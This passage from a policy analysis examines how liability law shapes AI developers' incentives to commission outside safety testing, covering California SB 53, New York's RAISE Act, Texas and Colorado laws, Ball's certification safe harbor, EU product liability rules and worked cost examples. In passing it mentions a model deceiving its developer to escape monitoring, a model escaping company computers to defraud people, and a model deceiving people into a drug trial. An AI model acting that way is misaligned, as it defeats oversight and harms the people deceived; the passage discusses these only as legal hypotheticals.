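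SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, replaces most of this with disclosure requirements. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that includes a description of how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", though it may lawfully report that none were.

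An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The legislature dropped the requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that, without third-party verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in egregious cases.

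SB 53 could matter in a private lawsuit even though only the attorney general can recover its civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law preserves people's existing rights and remedies, and it penalises a developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. So if a developer's framework promises outside testing and the developer skips it, a plaintiff can point to both a broken promise and a statutory violation. The developer may redact published documents, but it must keep the full versions for five years, so plaintiffs can request them in discovery.

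In its findings, the legislature describes published safety frameworks as an "industry best practice" and states that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". A plaintiff might cite the first phrase as evidence of industry custom, although it refers to frameworks, not outside evaluations.

The law's scope limits these effects. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A chatbot user's suicide is not the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent, so the family suing Alder would struggle to base a negligence per se claim on it. Developers also don't have to report every alarming test result to the state. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count as a critical safety incident, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behavior.

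New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same thresholds, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the act, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

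The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) forbids, among other things, developing or deploying an AI system that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. A defendant is not liable under the act if it discovered the violation through testing, including red-teaming. A defendant that found the violation through internal review can also be protected if it followed a recognised risk management framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

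An adverse finding helps the plaintiff prove notice in an ordinary injury suit, but under TRAIGA it can help the developer avoid a penalty. The protection is narrow because only the attorney general can enforce the act, and the prohibition requires intent, which few developers are likely to have. If a Texas family sued Alder for negligence, the defence would not apply, and Alder would have to explain to jurors what it did after the test.

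Colorado's 2024 act required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. A developer that met the act's requirements was presumed to have used such care. A developer that found a violation through red-teaming or internal review, fixed it and followed NIST's framework would also have had an affirmative defence. This improves on the Texas wording because the developer must fix the violation as well as find it. But lawmakers postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027 and drops the duty of reasonable care on which the presumption depended.

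### Proposals to exchange certification for protection

The most developed proposal for a liability shield is policy researcher Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under this proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would receive a safe harbor from all tort liability for harm caused by other people's misuse of their models.

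A developer would lose the shield for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent behaviour, and the private body that certified it could withdraw the shield if the developer broke the standards. The shield would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, for instance if a model escaped from the company's computers and defrauded people. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, the commission could revoke that certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection.

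Ball also offers weaker versions of the safe harbor. For harm above some threshold, such as $500 million in property damage, it could become a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or not apply at all. Alternatively, a presumption could replace the safe harbor for all claims, though Ball expects that some developers would then decline to join.

Courts would have difficulty applying the word "misuse" in cases like Alder's. If a court accepted OpenAI's argument in *Raine* that violating the terms of use is misuse, Ball's safe harbor might bar the family's claim. If it treated the conversations as ordinary use by a vulnerable customer, the certificate would give no immunity. A statute would need to define misuse, because developers write their own terms and could otherwise expand their immunity by prohibiting more uses.

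California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, was based on a similar idea. An early version would have given developers certified by private organisations an affirmative defence in suits over personal injury and property damage. The bill stalled. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, supported this approach and still promotes independent verification organisations.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, also involves outside evaluators, but according to The Next Web it would not require them to be licensed. It would override some state laws, and Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording. Legislators would have less reason to give an evaluator's certificate legal force if nobody had checked the evaluator's competence or independence, so Ball's licensed certifiers are a better basis for a shield in that respect.

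### The argument over a shield

Supporters of a shield can point out that an evaluator's report may become the best evidence against a developer that tests honestly, while the developer's credit for commissioning the report depends on a jury years later. A statute could make that credit certain and tell developers in advance what reasonable care requires. Fathom argues that AI will have changed so much by the time a case reaches a verdict that companies will learn little from the outcome about what to do next.

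Ball adds that judges and jurors have no particular expertise in AI, and that a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. He compares AI to electricity and the telephone network, whose providers are largely protected when customers misuse them. He also notes that only about half the money paid in tort litigation reaches the injured, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal programme that compensates people for vaccine injuries. His safe harbor, unlike that programme, has no compensation fund, which weakens the comparison as support for his proposal.

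The main objection to Ball's safe harbor is that it would leave injured people to bear losses caused by a developer's carelessness. A developer that took reasonable care already has a defence to negligence, and the safe harbor has an exception for gross negligence. The claims it would newly defeat are therefore mostly those in which a jury would have found the developer careless, but not grossly so. The people left with those losses would include bystanders who never used the model and had no chance to negotiate.

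The strength of that objection depends on how often juries are wrong. If hindsight leads them to find many careful developers negligent, as Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment with a flooded river suggests it might, a shield would correct some of those mistakes, but if juries are usually right, it would mainly excuse negligence. Nobody has measured jurors' error rate in AI cases.

A certificate is also a weak basis for immunity. Ball observes that developers update their models almost weekly, but the auditors he proposes would visit once a year. A private body might keep up by monitoring continuously, as he hopes. Until one does, a developer could be protected from liability for a version of its chatbot that no auditor has seen. Michigan's experience is also relevant, because the state gave up a liability shield based on tests far more demanding than any AI evaluation.

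A rebuttable presumption looks like the better option at present. A statute could limit it to the version and the risk that the evaluator tested, and withdraw it if the developer hid an adverse finding or failed to act on one. As *Milburn* shows, the protection it gave would depend on how the statute worded the requirement for rebuttal. If the family could defeat the presumption with the evidence they already needed to prove negligence, Alder would gain almost nothing. If they had to discredit the whole standard, the presumption might protect Alder nearly as well as immunity. Requiring them to show a specific danger that the evaluation missed, or that Alder knew about and did not address, would fall between the two.

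### Proposals to widen liability

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, settling the dispute over whether a chatbot is one. It would also create a federal product liability claim that injured people, states and the US attorney general could bring. The bill offers no immunity in exchange for testing. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

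The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from advanced AI, has written two model bills for state legislators. One of them, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would classify frontier models as products even when developers provide them as a service. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would have to consider whether the developer's testing before release was reasonable in "scope, rigor, and independence". Relevant points would include whether red-teamers had enough time and access, whether the developer tested again after changing the model, and whether it recorded any decision to release despite known risks.

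This would reverse much of Pennsylvania's rule from the scaffold case. Alder could present its evaluator's work in a design defect claim, and the family could present the gaps in it. Compliance with a regulation or voluntary standard would not defeat liability by itself. Developers would have to keep test results and related records for six years. If Alder could not produce them, the court could infer that they would have hurt its case. This would address the temptation, which the common law leaves open, to keep no record of a bad result, but it would do little about tests that a developer never runs.

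The bill mixes the developer's conduct with the condition of the product, which leaves courts to work out how much weight to give good testing of a plainly dangerous chatbot, or poor testing of one that was not plainly dangerous.

The second bill would make testing almost irrelevant to compensation. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) explains that a frontier developer would be strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused $1 billion in property damage, whether in one event or over any 12-month period. Victims could sue without proving carelessness or a defect, so even thorough testing would not be a defence. The institute's reason is that victims cannot see the design and safety decisions they would otherwise have to prove. Thorough testing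 would still help a developer if it prevented the catastrophe.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. It expressly treats software as a product, so European courts will not need to decide whether a hosted chatbot is one, which is disputed in the United States. Liability does not depend on fault. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The damage can include medically recognised psychological harm. The directive provides for compensation but not punitive damages.

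Suppose Alder releases a chatbot in Germany in 2027 and a user's family sues there. The family first has to present enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible. The court can then order Alder to disclose relevant evidence, such as the evaluator's report, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. This will be a considerable change in many European countries, which have nothing like American discovery.

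If Alder fails to hand over evidence it was ordered to disclose, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective. The same presumption applies in two other situations:

- The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk of the damage that the person suffered.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

Another presumption could matter more for AI. The court must presume a defect or a causal link if the family shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, particularly because of technical complexity. Alder can rebut any of these presumptions, and an outside evaluation may be its best way to do so.

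Alder could also invoke the state-of-knowledge defence, by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Some member states may choose not to allow this defence. Where it exists, Alder's own knowledge is irrelevant. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the earlier version of the defence as referring to the most advanced accessible knowledge. A clean result from one evaluator therefore gives the defence only modest support, since a better method might already have existed elsewhere. An adverse finding about the same defect would defeat the defence, and a published evaluation of a rival's chatbot might also do so.

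The relevant period can also extend beyond release, because it includes the time the product remains within the maker's control. For a hosted chatbot that Alder keeps updating, that could be years. If researchers publish a new test in 2028 for failures in long conversations, Alder may no longer be able to say that those failures were undiscoverable.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with what the act calls systemic risk, to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out these duties in more detail. Developers that sign its safety chapter also commit to having qualified independent external evaluators test these models. They can skip the external testing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if they searched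 early and could not find a suitable evaluator.

Signing the code gives a developer a way to show regulators that it is meeting the act, but does not shield it from claims by injured people. Article 40, which Hurwitz and Lu quote, creates a stronger presumption for models that follow formally adopted European standards, but it covers only conformity with the act's own requirements and does not establish that a chatbot was free of defects. Because the code is voluntary, breaching it would not automatically trigger the directive's presumption. The family would have to show that Alder broke the act itself, and that the rule it broke was meant to protect people against the harm they suffered. That would be easier after a cyberattack carried out with a model's help than after one user's death, since the testing rules concern systemic risks.

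## Models of how liability changes the incentive to test

Plaintiffs can usually obtain a developer's test reports, and an adverse finding that nobody acted on may be their best evidence. A developer that knows this might decide not to hire an evaluator.

### Ramakrishnan's argument

Ramakrishnan argues that liability can discourage AI developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid bad news about their products, and the risk of a lawsuit adds another, because a record of diligence can help the plaintiff as well as the defendant. For the same reason, a company that has found something worrying may avoid studying it further.

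This problem is familiar from litigation over toxic substances, but Ramakrishnan thinks it is worse for AI. Makers of cars and chemicals also answer to regulators who can order tests and reports, while American AI developers face much weaker rules. The companies that build the leading models have most of the expertise on them. If these companies don't look for a danger, outsiders may be unable to find it.

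Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that documenting risk management more openly can both make frontier AI safer and reduce developers' costs. Which view is right for a given developer depends largely on how much it would cost to fix the flaws a test reveals.

### A worked example

Suppose Alder is deciding whether to have an evaluator test a new model. All the numbers here are invented. The model has a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw, and an unfixed flaw causes $100 million of harm half the time. The test costs $0.5 million and catches 80 percent of flaws. If the harm occurs, the plaintiff's chance of winning depends on what Alder did:

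- If Alder ran no test, the plaintiff wins 40 percent of the time.
- If a test missed the flaw, the plaintiff wins 20 percent of the time, because Alder can show that it took care.
- If Alder ignored a finding, the plaintiff wins 70 percent of the time and the damages double to $200 million.

| Alder's plan | Calculation, in millions of dollars | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 | $2.0 million |
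| Test, and fix any flaw found for $3 million | 0.5 + (0.1 × 0.8 × 3) + (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 100) | $0.94 million |
| Test, and ignore any flaw found | 0.5 + (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 200) + (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 100) | $6.3 million |

If the fix costs $3 million, liability gives Alder a good reason to test. Testing and then ignoring the result costs Alder more than three times as much as never testing.

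Suppose the fix costs F million dollars. Testing and fixing then costs 0.7 + 0.08F million dollars, which exceeds the $2.0 million cost of not testing when F is above 16.25. But if Alder did find the flaw, it would fix it at any cost below $70 million, because ignoring it would cost 0.5 × 0.7 × $200 million. When the fix costs between $16.25 million and $70 million, Alder therefore saves money by not testing, even though it would fix the flaw if it found it.

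The public would want Alder to test more often than that. When everyone's losses are counted, not just Alder's, the untested model has an expected cost of $5 million, while testing and fixing it costs $1.5 million + 0.08F. Testing is therefore worthwhile for society if the fix costs less than $43.75 million.

Developers seldom know what a repair will cost until they know what is wrong. Suppose the fix is equally likely to cost $3 million or $100 million. Alder would make the cheap repair but skip the expensive one and risk the lawsuit, so testing would cost it $3.62 million on average, and it would not test. If juries treated an ignored finding no more harshly than a missing test, testing would cost $1.62 million on average, and Alder would test. Heavy punishment for ignoring a finding can therefore deter a test that might have led to a cheap repair. With the lighter punishment, however,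 Alder would leave any flaw unfixed if the repair cost more than $20 million.

### When failing to test is careless

One reply to Ramakrishnan is that failing to look for risks can itself be negligent. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that releases a model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it or adding effective safeguards. Someone then uses the model to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think the company could plausibly be liable under existing law.

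If not testing raises the plaintiff's chance of winning from 40 to 80 percent, it costs Alder $4.0 million, and the threshold rises from $16.25 million to $41.25 million, close to the level best for society. Alder would also test when it doesn't know whether the fix will cost $3 million or $100 million.

An 80 percent chance may be too high, because the family would have to prove causation without a report to help them. Jurors may also be less critical of a poor test than of no test, so Alder might pay for a test of the wrong risks just to have something to show them.

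Developers seem to want a testing record to show a court. In the cases Ramakrishnan found, each AI developer facing a claim over a model's dangerous behaviour argued that it had taken reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in *Raine*. None argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

Legislators could also increase the liability of developers that don't test. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer wrongfully injures someone and had not employed competent, independent evaluators to look for that kind of risk. In the example, doubling the damages for harm caused by an untested model has the same effect as doubling the plaintiff's chance of winning, so the threshold again rises to $41.25 million. Directors and officers could also be personally liable for certain catastrophes if the company had used no such evaluators. Another suggestion is to penalise a developer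 for omitting a precaution that even one comparable developer used, if the omission plausibly led to a catastrophe. That goes well beyond *T.J. Hooper*, in which Hand still had to decide whether tugs needed radios.

### Strict liability

Strict liability, which Gabriel Weil (2025) defends in *The Case for AI Liability*, would make a developer bear the full social cost of its activities. The developer would then invest in safety until further precautions cost more than they saved, and avoiding a test would not reduce its liability.

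The worked example supports this. If the plaintiff always wins, not testing costs Alder $5 million, and testing is worthwhile for Alder up to a fix cost of $43.75 million, the same limit as for society.

Strict liability could also encourage better tests. Weil expects courts in negligence cases to ask only whether a developer followed well-established safety practices, much as they ask whether a driver was texting but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians. A developer that must pay for harm even if it followed those practices has reason to look for methods that are not yet established. Ramakrishnan sees negligence as broader, and points out that a court can find the decision to release a dangerous product careless in itself.

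Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung listed strict liability in their 2024 article as one possible remedy for developers' reluctance to investigate. Ramakrishnan now considers it at most a partial remedy. Proof that a developer knew of a danger would still expose the developer to punitive damages and probably to larger awards for pain and suffering. Plaintiffs would also have to prove that the model caused the harm. If they could do so only 60 percent of the time, the threshold in the example would fall to $23.75 million.

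Strict liability also makes evidence of causation more damaging to the developer, because it may be all the plaintiff needs. Ramakrishnan describes a developer choosing between hosting a model, which creates logs of its use, and letting anyone download it. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to prove which model was involved. The developer has this reason to prefer the riskier release under both liability rules, but under negligence it also risks a jury finding the choice careless.

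Another objection is that a company's general counsel could no longer tell executives that better testing would help them in court. This objection seems weaker, since counsel could still point out that the company pays nothing for an injury it prevents.

### Harm that a developer could not pay for

A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so liability deters it less when the possible harm far exceeds its assets. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and a model that might cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The expected costs below follow from Ramakrishnan's figures.

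| Cost of the programme | Remaining risk | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the cheapest programme, which is the worst for society. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to choose either of the better programmes, because a jury might then excuse it. The figures support this only for the middle programme. If the developer always loses in court with the cheapest programme, the $50 million programme is the better choice if it cuts the chance of losing to below 40 percent. The $200 million programme would cost too much even if it guaranteed a win.

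Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes punitive damages for near misses. Suppose a model deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If jurors decide that deploying the model carried a 0.2 percent risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss was $2 billion. Split among the 100 victims, that would add $20 million in punitive damages to each award.

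That is 200 times the compensation, and Weil acknowledges that current law on punitive damages is an obstacle. The formula could also bring back the original problem, because an evaluator's estimate of catastrophic risk might become the basis for the award. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* warns that companies might work hard to eliminate the near misses without doing much about the catastrophic risk.

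Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance seems more likely to encourage testing. Developers would need more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities, and a developer that could not persuade an insurer to offer an affordable policy could deploy the model only if it had enough capital of its own. Weil expects developers to persuade insurers partly by demonstrating safety, and an outside evaluation would be an obvious way to do that.

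Either kind of liability is a weaker incentive to test if the developer can make someone else pay the damages. The model strict liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability.

### What the worked example leaves out

The example assumes Alder knows the chance of a flaw. If Alder were overconfident and put it at 2 percent, it would expect to lose only $0.4 million by not testing, less than the price of the test. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the companies keenest to release models may be those that most underestimate the danger. If so, liability would do the least to prompt testing at the companies that most need it.

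The example also assumes Alder can choose not to know about the flaw. But its own staff test the model, users complain and researchers publish findings about rival models, so Alder might learn of the flaw anyway. It would then have notice of the danger without getting credit for having looked for it.

Reputation also affects the incentive to test, and could strengthen or weaken it. Ramakrishnan cites studies suggesting that the risk of bad publicity from a lawsuit deters companies more than the damages do. A developer might test to prevent a public tragedy, or decline to test for fear that the report will leak.

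The example leaves out false alarms, settlements, legal fees and the value of a test outside court, such as in winning over a cautious customer. It also assumes Alder cares only about money. Ramakrishnan accepts that narrow self-interest does not explain everything AI companies do, but sees no good reason to assume they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

### Evidence from environmental self-audits

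No study appears to have measured whether liability changes how much AI developers test. The closest evidence comes from American laws on environmental self-audits, in which companies check their own compliance with pollution rules. From the early 1990s, many states protected companies that ran these audits. Some granted a privilege that kept the audits out of legal proceedings, and some granted companies immunity from penalties for violations they found and reported themselves.

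Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, compared toxic emissions across states and industries from 1989 to 2003. They estimated that privilege reduced emissions by 8 to 16 percent, depending on the statistical model, and that complete immunity raised them by about 5 to 12 percent. Their explanation is that both protections encourage audits, but complete immunity also removes much of the reason to prevent violations.

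Privilege and immunity are hard to separate in these data. Twenty states had both, while only four had privilege alone and two had immunity alone, so the separate estimates depend heavily on a few states and on when each law took effect. Adding the two estimates suggests that having both protections reduced a state's emissions by only about 4 percent. Guerrero and Innes also measured pollution, not audits, so they had to infer that companies were auditing more.

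Other research casts some doubt on that inference. *Turning Themselves In*, a study of companies that reported their own violations to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), found some evidence that state immunity laws encouraged reporting but no evidence that privilege did. Both findings could be true if privilege led companies to audit and make repairs without telling the government. Or privilege may have had little effect, and something else may have reduced emissions in those states.

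The EPA's own Audit Policy reduces or waives part of the penalty for companies that disclose and correct violations. An EPA research summary reports that studies of the policy found it does not improve compliance rates. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies did improve their compliance and environmental performance after disclosing violations and committing to police themselves. However, the companies that volunteer may be the ones that already intend to improve.

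In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico found that companies' self-reported violations were mostly minor, such as paperwork failures. If testing earned AI developers legal credit, they might likewise commission evaluations that were unlikely to find anything serious.

These studies modestly support Ramakrishnan's argument, because they suggest that companies respond to the legal consequences of examining themselves. They also suggest caution about a safe harbor for AI developers, since complete immunity seems to have increased pollution. But an environmental auditor usually checks a factory against written rules, while an AI evaluator may be looking for a danger nobody has described. The environmental laws also dealt mainly with government penalties, and an AI developer may fear a wrongful-death lawsuit more.

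### Regulation before release

Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to the liability rules would be enough, and proposes regulation that would require frontier developers to investigate and reduce their risks. Government officials or independent private experts would have the power to check the developers' work before anyone is harmed. In September 2024, Ramakrishnan wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better approach, but now thinks highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

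*Turning Themselves In* offers some support for outside oversight. It found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if the government had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. Inspection and self-examination may therefore work better together than alone.

Weil objects that regulators know less about the technology than the companies do, and that rules spread established precautions well but do little to encourage new ones. This objection is strongest against rules that prescribe particular safeguards. A duty to investigate lets the developer and its evaluators choose more of the method, though someone still has to decide whether they investigated thoroughly enough.

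In the worked example, a legal duty to test would remove the $16.25 million threshold, because Alder could no longer choose not to test. Alder would still have reason to prefer a lenient evaluator and a vague report. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could also specify that investigating and documenting risks counts as evidence of care. That would reward Alder for a thorough report without excusing it if it ignored the report's findings.
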